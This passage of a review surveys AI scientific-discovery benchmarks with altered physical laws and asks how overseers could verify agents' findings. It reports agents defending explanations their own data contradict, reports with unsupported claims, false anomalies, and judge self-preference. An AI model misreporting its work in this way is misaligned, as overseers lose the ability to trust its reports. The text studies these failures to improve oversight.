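In the altered gravity world, four of the five agents found an exponent near 2.3, but three of those four failed the forecasts. One of them had noticed that the orbit did not close. Under an inverse-square force, a planet returns to its closest point to the star after exactly 360 degrees. Under a $1/r^{2.3}$ force, for a nearly circular orbit, the angle is

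$$\frac{360^\circ}{\sqrt{3-2.3}} \approx 430^\circ$$

so the closest point moves round by about 70 degrees on every orbit. That is hard to miss over a few orbits, and it rules out the familiar law.

But orbits magnify small numerical errors. Suppose the agent has the exponent right but overestimates the strength of the force by 1%. On a nearly circular orbit, its predicted planet gets about 10 degrees further ahead with each revolution. After five revolutions it is about 51 degrees ahead, and its position is off by almost nine-tenths of the orbit's radius. A single cut-off of 0.10 is therefore lenient in a world with drag, which tends to shrink the difference between two laws' predictions, and strict in a world with orbits, where the difference keeps growing.

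Chauhan regards accumulated error as a plausible explanation for the three failures but has not tested it. One planned test would keep each agent's formula and refit its constants before forecasting. DiscoverPhysics already does something similar when an agent leaves constants unspecified.

### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

The drag agent disregarded evidence against its answer. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, found related failures in a realistic particle-physics simulation. Agents had to work out whether the arrival times of light at a detector buried in ice could distinguish muons from electrons. In 7 of 28 attempts, the agent reached a result that was correct under the conditions it cited, but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted or that it had applied too broadly. Four came from 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and three from eight attempts by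 two Gemini 2.5 models.

Three of the Claude agents measured how much of the light arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But when Eulig counted the light arriving within one nanosecond of the first flash in the same data, the averages were 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, so the muons had the sharper burst. Electron events contain much more light, and a few late arrivals lengthen the whole event, so most of its light falls in the first part. At 25 metres, where both particles produce very little light, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both.

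Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions the agent did not rely on, then running the simulator under those conditions to check. An overseer with access to the simulator could do this without knowing the true law. This check exposed four of the seven bad explanations. Exposing the other three required measuring a quantity that Eulig already knew was the right one. Eulig designed both checks after identifying the seven cases, so they may do less well on new ones. Passing them also doesn't show that an explanation is right, because a wrong one can still predict correctly everywhere anyone tests it.

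### Whether the observations could have settled it

An agent deserves blame for missing a law only if its observations could have revealed it. The drag agent's fitted exponent of 1.54 is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because any fit with a free exponent returns some value, and a formula with an extra adjustable number never fits the data worse. The fit has to improve enough to justify the extra number.

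Chauhan's planned test for this uses the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which adds a penalty for each adjustable number:

$$\text{BIC} = N\ln(E+\epsilon) + k\ln N$$

$N$ is the number of observations, $E$ the mean squared error of the best fit, $k$ the number of adjustable constants, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that keeps the formula defined when $E$ is zero. A lower BIC is better. Chauhan calculates the BIC for the familiar family of laws and subtracts the BIC for the wider family that includes the altered law. A positive difference favours the wider family.

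For drag, the familiar family has one constant and the wider family has two, because its exponent is also free. With 200 observations, the second constant adds a penalty of $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. The wider family's better fit outweighs that penalty if the familiar law's squared error is at least 2.7% larger, or about 16% larger with only 20 observations. The wider family's best fit must also pass both forecasts before Chauhan counts the altered law as identifiable.

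Chauhan had not finished these calculations, so nobody can yet say whether the agents failed all five altered spring trials because they reasoned badly or because the difference could not be detected in their data. Even the finished test would overstate what an agent could learn from the data, because the fitting program is told which family to try, while the agent has to work that out.

A more basic problem arises when no amount of a given kind of data could determine the unknown constants. In *LLM-IDEA* (2026), Shetty and Braga-Neto built a tool that looks for such cases by calculating how much each prediction changes when each unknown constant changes slightly. For example, if a force is $Aq/r^2$ and both the strength $A$ and the charge $q$ are unknown, doubling $A$ and halving $q$ leaves every prediction the same. An agent can therefore learn the product $Aq$ but not $A$ or $q$ separately.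 Measuring at more distances does not help, but adding a particle of known charge does.

When an agent stops improving, the tool reports whether the existing data are sufficient, a better experiment of the same kind would help, or the agent needs a different kind of experiment. An overseer could use these reports too, because an agent that claims to have measured $A$ alone from data that cannot determine it must be guessing or recalling. Such cases were uncommon when Shetty and Braga-Neto tested 62 systems from ODEBench, a collection of differential equations. The initial data were enough to determine the constants in 60 of them.

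### Faults in the answer key

In Chauhan's conservation world, the agent must find a quantity that stays constant through a series of events. Several agents found that $s\,v^2$, which resembles kinetic energy, was constant to within numerical precision. The agents were right, but Chauhan had not intended this quantity to be conserved, and the answer key did not include it. Chauhan kept these trials in the totals but draws no conclusions from them. Excluding this world, five trials combine good forecasts with the wrong law, four of them from the drag world.

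A builder knows the law written into the simulator but may not know all its consequences. Chauhan now plans to check that no simple unintended quantities also stay constant in a conservation world before any agent sees it.

DiscoverPhysics has a related fault, according to Shetty and Braga-Neto. In two of its public worlds, the rubric gives top marks for a distinction that no permitted experiment can reveal. All 15 entries that forecast accurately in those worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could reveal the answer. Some of the gap between forecasts and explanations may therefore come from the marking rather than the agents.

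## Changing published laws: NewtonBench, SciLaws-Bench and SciGame

Chauhan altered familiar laws so that an agent could not succeed by reciting them. Reciting often works when the laws are unaltered. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 on AI Feynman, a collection of mostly textbook physics formulas that researchers use to test equation-finding programs. GPT-6 wrote the right formula for 76% of the problems when given only descriptions of the variables and no data. A high score on such a collection is therefore weak evidence of discovery.

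Three other benchmarks therefore use altered laws, also known as counterfactual laws, on a larger scale than Chauhan's Synthetic Universes.

### NewtonBench: 108 altered laws

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, started with 12 well-known laws, one from each of 12 areas of physics. They changed an operation or a number in each formula, then changed the result again to make harder versions. One chain of changes to Newton's law of gravitation goes

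$$\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2} \;\to\; \frac{G'\,m_1m_2}{r^{1.5}} \;\to\; \frac{G'\,(m_1m_2)^2}{r^{1.5}} \;\to\; \frac{G'\,(m_1+m_2)^2}{r^{1.5}}$$

Each change would normally make the units inconsistent, so the constant's units change to compensate. Newton's $G$ has units of m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². In the first altered law $G'$ has units of m²·⁵ kg⁻¹ s⁻², and in the second m²·⁵ kg⁻³ s⁻², so the force still comes out in newtons. For this reason every law in NewtonBench contains at least one constant. A law with consistent units can still be implausible, as in another altered version where gravity grows with the square of the distance.

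Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, making 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses the inputs and sees the law's output. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system. For the speed of sound, for example, the agent chooses a gas and the distance to a wall, and the simulator returns the time an echo takes. The agent knows that this time is twice the distance divided by the speed, so it has to calculate the speed first and then work out how the speed depends on the gas. The agent gets ten rounds of up to 20 experiments each. An LLM judge then decides whether the submitted formula has the same form as the hidden law, ignoring the values of constants. The judge agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time.

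GPT-5 did best of the 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. It found 75.9% of the laws overall, but only 40.3% of the hardest laws in the most complex apparatus. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65.4% overall and 16.7% of that hardest group, and no other model found more than 6% of it. A tool for running Python code helped the weak models and slightly hurt most of the strong ones. GPT-4.1 rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models used the tool to refine a formula that already fitted well and stopped looking for a better one, but they call their evidence only suggestive.

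The simulator's readings in these tests were exact. When Zheng and colleagues added random noise for one model, GPT-5-mini, even the lowest level (0.0001) cut its accuracy by 12–16%. More noise cut it further, but the forecast error stayed fairly stable. A likely reason is that noise makes several formulas fit about equally well, so the agent picks a wrong one that forecasts almost as well as the right one. GPT-5-mini may also have been unusually sensitive to noise. In DiscoverPhysics, stronger models found some laws despite 5% noise.

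Another way to limit what a model can recall is to keep the law unchanged and hide the clues to it. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turned 97 physics problems into simulated experiments and removed the background in three stages: first the description of the situation, then the meaning of each variable, and finally the variables' names. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 66% of the problems with all the background visible, and 49%, 36% and 31% after the successive removals. The 66% includes problems that a model could solve by deduction from the description, with hardly any experiments. Models solved some problems with less background but failed them with more.

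### SciLaws-Bench: variants fitted to real data

SciLaws-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, appeared in September 2026. Its 118 problems come from current research in six disciplines and draw on 381 papers and about eight million data points. Each problem has two versions. In the "real" version, the agent gets scientific data whose true law is unknown and tries to beat the best published formula. In the "parallel" version, the agent experiments on a simulator that runs on an altered form of a published formula, so there is a right answer.

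Huang and colleagues ran their no-data test on 14 models to find out which published formulas the models already knew. Each model tried each formula five times and counted as remembering it if at least three attempts had the right form. All 14 models remembered the same 11 formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law for the absorption of light, and no model remembered any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 remembered the most, 44.1%, and GPT-6 remembered 33.9%, less than half its rate on AI Feynman. The test probably understates what models know, because a model that can't produce a formula from a list of variables may still recognise it after inferring its shape from data.

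To make a hidden variant, Huang and colleagues choose a published formula whose errors on the real data show little pattern. Several AI agents propose changes to it, such as an extra term for how the ground absorbs an earthquake's energy with distance. After checks on how well each candidate fits the data and whether it makes scientific sense, an AI judge picks one, favouring simple and plausible changes. The researchers then fit the new law's constants to the real data so that the simulator produces realistic values.

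The noise comes from real data too. It is based on the gaps between the actual measurements and the fitted law. If the measurements are consistently too high in some range, copying those gaps would in effect change the law, so Huang and colleagues subtract the local average first. A reading from the simulator is then

$$y = F(x) + \alpha R(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{V_F}{V_R}}\right)$$

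where $F$ is the hidden law, $R$ is a gap drawn at random from nearby measurements, and $V_F$ and $V_R$ are the variances of the law's values and of the gaps. (For quantities that span many powers of ten, the same sum uses logarithms.) Suppose $V_F$ is 9 and $V_R$ is 4. Then $\alpha$ is one half, which shrinks the variance of the noise to 1, and the law accounts for 90% of the variation in the readings. If the real noise is already weaker than that, $\alpha$ is 1 and the noise stays as it is.

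This keeps the law as a whole detectable despite the noise, but not necessarily the added term. If the term changes the readings only slightly, an agent could need a great many measurements to detect it.

An LLM judge compares the agent's formula with the hidden law and gives one of five scores:

| Structure score | What the agent recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or no valid formula |
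| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The whole hidden law |

GPT-6 averaged 0.72, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both averaged about 0.58. But an agent that submits the published formula from memory gets 0.5, so the share of laws recovered in full is more informative. GPT-6 fully recovered 42% of all the laws, and 39% of the laws based on the 46 formulas that no model remembered.

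Across all the models, memory helped agents recover the published part of a law but made no visible difference to whether they found the new part. Agents recovered at least the published form 92% of the time for formulas that every model remembered, and 61% of the time for formulas that no model remembered. They recovered the full law 12–13% of the time in both groups. With the Beer–Lambert law, all 14 models found the published form and none found the complete variant. They may have stopped at the familiar formula, or the added term's effect may have been too small to detect.

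### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.4-mini, a fairly weak model, judged the answers. Five researchers with scientific training checked its judgments by marking 135 of the same answers without knowing its scores. For structure, the judge matched the researchers' majority score 66.7% of the time and was within one level of it 98.5% of the time. Agreement between the judge and the researchers was 0.84 on a scale that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

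That is good enough for comparing averages, although a single score could easily be off by one level. But the experts and the judge all had the hidden law, so their agreement shows only that a weak model can compare two formulas about as reliably as a scientist can.

### Good fits and valid laws

In the real version, each formula gets one score for how well it predicts held-out data and another for validity, which is the share of requirements from the scientific literature that it meets. A requirement might be that a quantity never goes negative, or that it levels off at high pressure. A formula that contains a hidden lookup table or too many fitted numbers gets zero for validity.

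Huang and colleagues compared pairs of formulas for the same problem and found that the better-fitting formula was also the more valid one in only 53.6% of 9,279 comparisons, counting ties in validity as half. If fit and validity were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. Counting ties as half pulls the figure towards 50%, so the link is somewhat stronger among pairs that differ in validity. When one formula fitted better than the other by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, agreement rose to 66.4%.

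Qwen3.7-Max fit the data on how gold absorbs neutrons better than any other model. But its formula included a second peak that isn't in the data, and it met two of the five requirements. It got zero for validity because it also broke the rule against hidden numbers. On measurements of the proton's electric charge distribution, eight of the 14 models got zero for fit, but seven of those eight met every requirement.

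In one attempt on the proton problem, for example, GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas that fitted the available measurements about equally well. At the far end of the test range, their predictions ran from 0.09 to 1.02. All the formulas behaved sensibly where there were data, so choosing between them was close to guessing.

In this version, a law counts as valid if it agrees with what scientists already expect. This test is useful for catching nonsense, but it could reject a correct, surprising law or accept a wrong one.

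### Proposing a law and choosing it

Some agents found a better law than the one they submitted. In the parallel version of the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, the hidden law was an exponential. GPT-5.5 fitted both an exponential and a quadratic to its measurements, but submitted the quadratic and scored 0.25.

An exponential that matches GPT-5.5's quadratic in 1958, 1992 and 2026 never differs from it by more than about 1.3 parts per million in between, so the two are hard to tell apart over that period. By 2100 they would be almost 150 parts per million apart, but the simulator accepts no dates after 2026.

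Huang and colleagues looked for this pattern more widely in 66 of the real problems by recovering the formulas each agent had tried and scoring them on the held-out data. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best formula it tried beat the one it submitted by an average of 0.14 in fit. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03–0.04. Several weaker models had found formulas about as good as the leading models' but then submitted worse ones.

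In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini made 20 separate attempts at each of the 118 real problems. Given the task description and all the training data, the same model then looked at the formulas in groups of five and chose the one it judged best. In 60% of the groups, it passed over a formula that was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity and better on one of them. Going from five attempts to 20 raised the best available scores by about five points out of 100, but the scores of the chosen formulas rose by less than two.

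Part of this gap is unavoidable even for a perfect selector. The "best" formula is the one that turned out best on data the selector never saw, and some of its advantage may be luck.

The experiment still comes closest of anything in these benchmarks to testing an overseer. GPT-5.4-mini received finished theories and the evidence for them, but not the answer, and had to decide which theories to trust. More proposals helped it little because it couldn't reliably recognise the good ones. If a weak overseer has the same trouble, a better discovering agent will produce better theories, but the overseer will fail to pick them out.

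The selector's task differed from real oversight. It had to choose one of five formulas, while an overseer can reject them all. It was also judging its own work and couldn't run new experiments. Because the true laws behind the real data are unknown, Huang and colleagues could only say that it chose worse formulas, not that it chose false ones. They could have tested for false choices in the parallel worlds, but they did not run the experiment there.

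### SciGame: the same task with and without the change

A model may fail on an altered law because it relies on its memory of the original, or because the altered law is harder. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026; not the EvoSCM team) makes a more controlled comparison. Each of its 44 laws comes in an original and an altered version with the same inputs, outputs and limits on experiments. Twenty are classics such as Hooke's law. The other 24 come from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of the models tested.

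Agents face each law under three conditions: with no data, with a fixed set of four observations, and with experiments they choose themselves. In the third condition, an agent has to keep at least two hypotheses, state its confidence in each, and predict the result of every experiment under each hypothesis before seeing it. It can stop once its confidence in one hypothesis passes a threshold.

Strict success means finding the exact formula. The looser standard only requires every forecast to fall within a set tolerance. The results below are for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, when it had to find the law without a list of candidates, with strict success first and the looser standard in brackets.

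| Laws | No data | Four fixed observations | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, original | 36.7% (56.7%) | 66.7% (100%) | 63.3% (100%) |
| Classic, altered | 0% (0%) | 0% (20.0%) | 1.7% (95.0%) |
| New, original | 0% (23.6%) | 20.8% (90.3%) | 19.4% (100%) |
| New, altered | 0% (0%) | 9.7% (41.7%) | 16.7% (98.6%) |

None of the nine models recovered a single altered classic under the strict standard when given four fixed observations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the original laws hinders the models, but this seems doubtful for GPT-6 Astra. When it ran its own experiments, its forecasts were accurate for 95% of the altered classics, and the original laws do not give accurate forecasts in the altered worlds. So it had rejected the familiar law based on the evidence and failed only to find the exact formula. Strong models often fitted a polynomial that gave accurate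 forecasts instead.

The strict standard is also very hard to meet. GPT-6 Astra failed it on about a third of the original classic laws, even though all its forecasts for them were accurate. The altered laws often contain extra terms or awkward exponents, which make an exact match even harder regardless of what the agent remembers.

Another part of SciGame gives better evidence that memory misleads agents. The agent sees both the original and altered formulas and only has to work out which one is in force. With four fixed observations of the classics, GPT-5.6 Luna's strict success was 90% when the original law was true and 40% when the altered one was, and Qwen3.7 Plus scored 82% and 38%. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% and 97%. The altered formulas are still more complicated to write out, but the agents no longer had to invent them. The weaker models seem to have favoured the law they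 knew, which would be a serious fault in an overseer.

Choosing between two formulas also takes far fewer experiments than finding one. On the laws from new papers, GPT-6 Astra identified the right formula after one experiment more than 95% of the time, by the looser standard. When agents had to find the altered laws themselves, successful attempts mostly took 9 to 64 steps. This is encouraging for oversight, but a major limitation is that the agents knew one of the two formulas was true, whereas an overseer with a single proposal can't assume that it is.

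### A good explanation with a wrong formula

SciGame also grades each agent's written explanation. GPT-6 Astra, also a contestant, grades the explanations and is given the true law. It checks whether each explanation correctly describes the effects of the inputs, draws a valid consequence from them, and makes only claims the evidence supports.

On the altered laws from new papers, GPT-5.6 Terra gave better explanations but much worse formulas when it chose its own experiments than when it was given four fixed observations. Its average explanation score was 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.64, but its forecasts were accurate in only 5.6% of attempts, compared with 30.6%. It found the exact formula in 1.4% of attempts when it chose its own experiments.

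An explanation can be right that one quantity rises with another, and even about roughly how fast, when the formula beside it is wrong. The judge also marks an agent's last explanation even if the attempt failed, so some marked explanations may have had no usable formula. These scores are averages, so they don't show how often a good explanation came with a bad formula. But they suggest that an overseer who reads only the explanation could greatly overrate the result.

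### What changing a law leaves in place

Changing a law prevents models from recalling the answer. None of SciGame's nine models found an altered law when they had to come up with it themselves without data, even by the looser standard.

Changing a published law still leaves the agent with much useful information. The agent usually knows which quantities matter, because the benchmark names them, and PhysGym's results show how much names and descriptions can help. It also knows roughly what kind of formula to expect. In SciLaws-Bench, the published formula is a large part of the answer and is worth half the marks.

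Knowledge of general theory also helps, even with laws that a model has never seen. Without being given any data, GPT-6 Astra made accurate forecasts for 23.6% of the unaltered laws from papers published after its stated cutoff. Some of those papers' contents may have been in its training data, but it could also have derived part of the answer from older physics. Deriving answers this way is a legitimate scientific skill, but it is different from learning a law by experiment.

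Models can also become familiar with the alterations. Zheng and colleagues have published all 108 of NewtonBench's altered laws, so later models may have trained on them. Even without seeing the list, a model could learn that benchmark builders often change an exponent or add a term, and try those changes first.

SciGame's instructions also tell the agent that its world's laws may differ from familiar ones. This warning gives the agent a reason to distrust its memory and test for changes, so its score can't show whether it would have noticed a change without it.

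## LongChang: finding an altered law without being told to look for one

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LongChang, a test that drops the warning that the physics may be unusual. It opens with the instruction "Explore freely and report what you learn," then lists commands without setting a research task. DiscoverPhysics also hides its laws, but Wiemann and colleagues tell the agent to find them. In LongChang, the agent has to notice that something is odd and decide that it is worth pursuing.

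### The glass room

The world is a simulated room with a few balls and boxes and, in some scenes, coloured floor tiles. One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. In one altered scene, heavier objects fall more slowly, so a ball four times as heavy as another accelerates half as fast. In another, every third collision between the red and blue balls throws both of them upward. In a third, the green ball copies the red ball's launch velocity 12 seconds after each launch, when the agent may be doing something else.

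An agent has up to 100 turns. In each turn, it writes a note about what it has seen and why it is acting, then gives one command, such as pushing, throwing, grasping or releasing an object, or waiting. The simulator returns the objects' positions and motion as numbers.

The agent can also build instruments. It has no ready-made parts, so it must specify the shapes, masses, joints and springs, and GPT-6 Astra reviews each design before the simulator installs it. The agent can then read the angle of each hinge and how far each sliding part has moved. A pendulum hanging at an angle, for example, would reveal a sideways pull.

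In one scene, a hidden force drives the red ball north but pauses for ten seconds whenever the agent pushes or throws anything. While GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball, the stopped red ball started moving again by itself. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would also reset the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

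When the agent stops or runs out of turns, it writes a report. Every conclusion must cite the turns that support it and state which assumptions the agent did and didn't check. The report can include only interpretations that already appear in the agent's notes, with the same degree of uncertainty. This prevents the agent from making up a neat explanation afterwards, but it also means a law the agent works out while writing the report doesn't count.

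### A correct law and a supported report

An LLM judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, then makes two separate decisions about the report, with access to the hidden law and the complete session record.

The law counts as correct if the report identifies what the altered law does, which objects it affects, what triggers it, and any constants the agent could have measured. A different account of the mechanism is acceptable if it predicts the same results for every experiment the agent could have run. Qwen lost half its marks in DiscoverPhysics for an equivalent force law that would probably count as correct under this rule.

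The report passes the check for support if the recorded experiments justify all its claims, at the level of certainty it gives them. It can pass without stating the altered law, because accurate observations and partial findings count as supported. A lucky guess can pass the check for correctness but not the one for support. Yang and colleagues count a discovery when a report passes both checks.

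They tested 12 models. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other 11 made none. Claude Opus 5 came close to Astra on correctness, naming the right law in 16.7% of runs against Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the support check. Astra's passed in 97.6% of runs. The published rates fit three runs per scene, or 42 altered runs per model, which gives these counts:

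| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right law, supported report | 7 | 0 |
| Right law, unsupported report | 1 | 7 |
| Wrong or incomplete law, supported report | 34 | 0 |
| Wrong or incomplete law, unsupported report | 0 | 35 |

The one Astra report that failed the support check was also one of the eight with the right law.

### What an overseer would see

An overseer who doesn't know the hidden law could still do most of the support check by following each citation to the recorded turn and judging whether the result justifies the claim. This would find almost nothing wrong with Astra's reports. But 34 of the 41 reports that passed had missed some or all of the law. One showed that the red balls Astra tested attract each other, but not how the attraction changes with distance or whether it applies to other red balls. Such a report isn't false, and the overseer would be mistaken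 only if they took it for the whole law.

The report's list of unchecked assumptions might prevent that, but only for gaps the agent has thought of. The support rate also doesn't fall when the laws get harder to find. Yang and colleagues had an LLM build three harder scenes from mistakes that Astra had made and corrected in earlier sessions. Astra found none of the new laws, but all of its reports were still supported.

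Opus 5's reports pose the opposite problem, because all 42 made unsupported claims, including the seven with the right law. An overseer who applied the support check strictly would reject them all, and a more lenient one would still have to tell those seven from the other 35.

Agents can give right answers that don't depend on the evidence, so Opus might be guessing while Astra reasons. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence behind the correct answers in a set of scientific data problems, and Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit, often after noticing that the evidence was gone. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on older models ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the sessions examined and left claims untested in 53%.

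But the support check is also very strict, because a report fails if it contains a single bad claim. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of passing, a report with three claims would pass 73% of the time and one with 20 claims only 12%. One careless claim is also weak evidence about the others. Eulig planted a false statement in the instructions for five of his particle-physics agents. All five rejected it because of their data, but one then defended its own choice of measurement with three claims that its data contradicted.

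LongChang's results fit this explanation fairly well. The seven models that never passed the support check each built a working instrument in at least 33 of their 45 sessions, and at least 16.8% of their actions failed. The other five each built one in at most 16 sessions, and at most 12.2% of their actions failed. An agent that builds an instrument and has more failed actions has more to report and more chances to misreport it. Yang and colleagues don't publish the number of claims per report, which would help show how much this explains Opus's zero.

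### Exchange or flip

In the colour scene, the red and blue balls collide and each takes on the other's colour. When they collide again, they return to their original colours. The balls may be exchanging colours, or each may be separately flipping between red and blue. An agent can't learn which by repeating this collision, because both explanations predict the same result every time.

GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls instead.

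| Colours before the collision | After, if balls exchange colours | After, if each ball flips |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Blue, red | Blue, red |
| Red, red | Red, red | Blue, blue |

Both balls stayed red, which rules out flipping.

Other explanations remain. The two red balls would also have stayed red if one of them took no part in the effect, so it matters whether each changes colour when it hits a blue ball. Balls might also flip between red and blue only when they meet a ball of a different colour. With two colours, this looks the same as an exchange. A green ball would distinguish the two, because under an exchange a red ball that hits a green one turns green.

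Overseers could ask for any of these tests without knowing the hidden law. They could also check the agent's record for a test whose result could have contradicted its explanation. A long list of red–blue collisions would look like a lot of evidence but contain no such test.

### The normal scene

One scene has three balls, a grey tile and no altered law. It tests whether agents report anomalies that aren't there. Yang and colleagues say that 13 of the 36 reports on this scene (36.1%) were rejected for claiming a false anomaly or giving an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics.

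In one of the rejected reports, DeepSeek-Flash gave a ball equal pushes on and off the grey tile, saw that the ball travelled further on the tile, and concluded that the tile had less friction, but the tile is only decoration. The ball was already moving before each push, and a push in LongChang adds to an object's existing motion.

To illustrate the size of this error with invented numbers, suppose friction slows a ball by 1 unit of speed per second everywhere, and a push adds 2 units of speed. The ball rolls a distance equal to the square of its starting speed divided by twice the deceleration. From rest, it rolls $2^2/2 = 2$ bricks. If it is already drifting forward at 0.5, it rolls $2.5^2/2 \approx 3.1$ bricks. An agent that assumes the ball started at speed 2 both times would conclude that the tile has 36% less friction. The agent could have avoided this error by starting the ball from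 rest each time, and an overseer could have caught it because the record shows how the ball was moving before each push.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), an analysis of how generative AI produces false positives in science, argues that a control of this kind has to go through the entire procedure, including the steps that select results. A control that skips some steps makes false positives look rarer than they are. LongChang's normal scene meets this standard because the agent gets the same instructions, tools and reporting rules as in the altered scenes.

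False discoveries matter more when altered laws are rare. Suppose an agent reports an anomaly in 90% of altered worlds and 36% of normal ones. If 14 out of 15 worlds are altered, as in LongChang, about 97% of its reports come from altered worlds. If only one in ten is altered, the figure drops to 22%. Real laboratories are surely closer to the second case, because most odd readings there have ordinary causes.

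The normal scene has only three reports per model, which is too few to rank models. A model that makes a false claim half the time would still produce three clean reports in one case out of eight. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had all their reports rejected, and five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, had none rejected. Opus's clean record is consistent with its zero for support elsewhere. In the normal scene, the judge is told to skip the support check and look mainly at whether the report still contains a false anomaly, so an agent that does very little can pass.

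### Hints, longer sessions and instruments

Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra.

| Change | Discoveries without it | Discoveries with it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to look for altered laws and given a clue | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Limit raised from 100 to 500 turns | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Able to build instruments | 4.8% | 16.7% |

The hint included a warning that the laws might be altered, the task of finding the altered ones, and a clue about the particular scene. With it, Astra found more laws and took an average of 31 turns instead of 39. It still failed in more than 70% of runs, so failing to notice the anomaly can't be the only obstacle. The test doesn't separate the effect of the clue from that of the task, and the gain of five runs out of 42 could be chance.

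The longer limit made no difference because Astra stopped after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions still open. The same model is very good at learning how unfamiliar worlds work when it has a goal. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of novel interactive environments, as 63%, or 99% with a special software adapter. The agent has levels to complete in that test, whereas in LongChang it has to judge for itself when to stop, because nothing tells it that a law is still incomplete.

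Access to instruments raised the number of discoveries from two to seven. Yet Astra built a working instrument in only 11 of its 45 sessions in the main test, and Yang and colleagues caution that the comparison measures the effect of being allowed to build instruments, not of using them. The building instructions themselves may have led Astra to measure more carefully.

### How far to trust the grades

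GPT-6.1 Sol graded every report, and Yang and colleagues do not compare its verdicts with those of human experts or another judge. They used no human annotation, and they warn that LLM judges may endorse unsupported findings. Huang and colleagues did check the SciLaws-Bench judge against human researchers.

The judge and the most successful agent also come from the same company. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges tend to be too generous to their own answers and to those of related models, even when a program could check the criteria. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four families of open-weight models each supported their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points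 more than the other judges did. Neither study tested GPT-6.1 Sol.

A bias of that size couldn't produce the gap between 41 supported reports and none. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, passed the support check in only 38.1% of runs and never found the right law, so the judge doesn't automatically pass reports from OpenAI models. But on correctness alone, Astra leads Opus by eight reports to seven, and a single changed verdict would erase that lead. The claim that only one model made any discoveries therefore depends heavily on the support check, which requires more judgment than comparing a stated law with the hidden one. Having people re-grade Opus's seven correct reports would test that claim with little effort.

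## BoxingGym: testing an explanation by what a novice can predict from it

LongChang needs a judge that knows the hidden law, but *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations without one. An AI agent, the scientist, runs ten experiments in a simulated world and writes a short explanation of what it learned. A second AI, the novice, runs no experiments and has to predict new cases from that explanation. If the novice predicts well, it has presumably learned something from the explanation.

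BoxingGym has ten worlds, each based on an existing scientific model, so the form of each law is already known. The simulator draws the law's parameters at random, and the results also vary by chance. In the infection world, for example, the scientist picks a time and learns how many people are infected by then. In the two worlds that simulate human participants, a statistical model generates a choice or judgment and a language model puts it into words. Gandhi and colleagues ran the worlds with and without telling the scientist what the numbers represented.

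### Scoring the experiments

BoxingGym scores the scientist's choice of experiments separately from its explanation, using the expected information gain, or EIG:

$$\text{EIG}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid d)}\Big[H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta\mid y,d)]\Big]$$

Here $d$ is an experiment, $y$ is its result, $\theta$ is the law's hidden numbers, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The EIG is the uncertainty about the hidden numbers before the experiment minus the uncertainty after it, averaged over the possible results.

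Suppose a signal is equally likely to come from any of four squares, which is two bits of uncertainty. A detector that covers two squares always halves the possibilities, so its EIG is one bit. A detector that covers one square has a one-in-four chance of finding the source, which would remove both bits. Otherwise three squares remain, and it removes 0.42 bits. Its EIG is $0.25\times 2 + 0.75\times 0.42 \approx 0.81$ bits, so the wider detector is the better choice.

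For most of the worlds there is no exact formula, so a program estimates the EIG by simulation:

$$\widehat{\text{EIG}}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(y_n\mid\theta_{n,0},d)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y_n\mid\theta_{n,m},d)}$$

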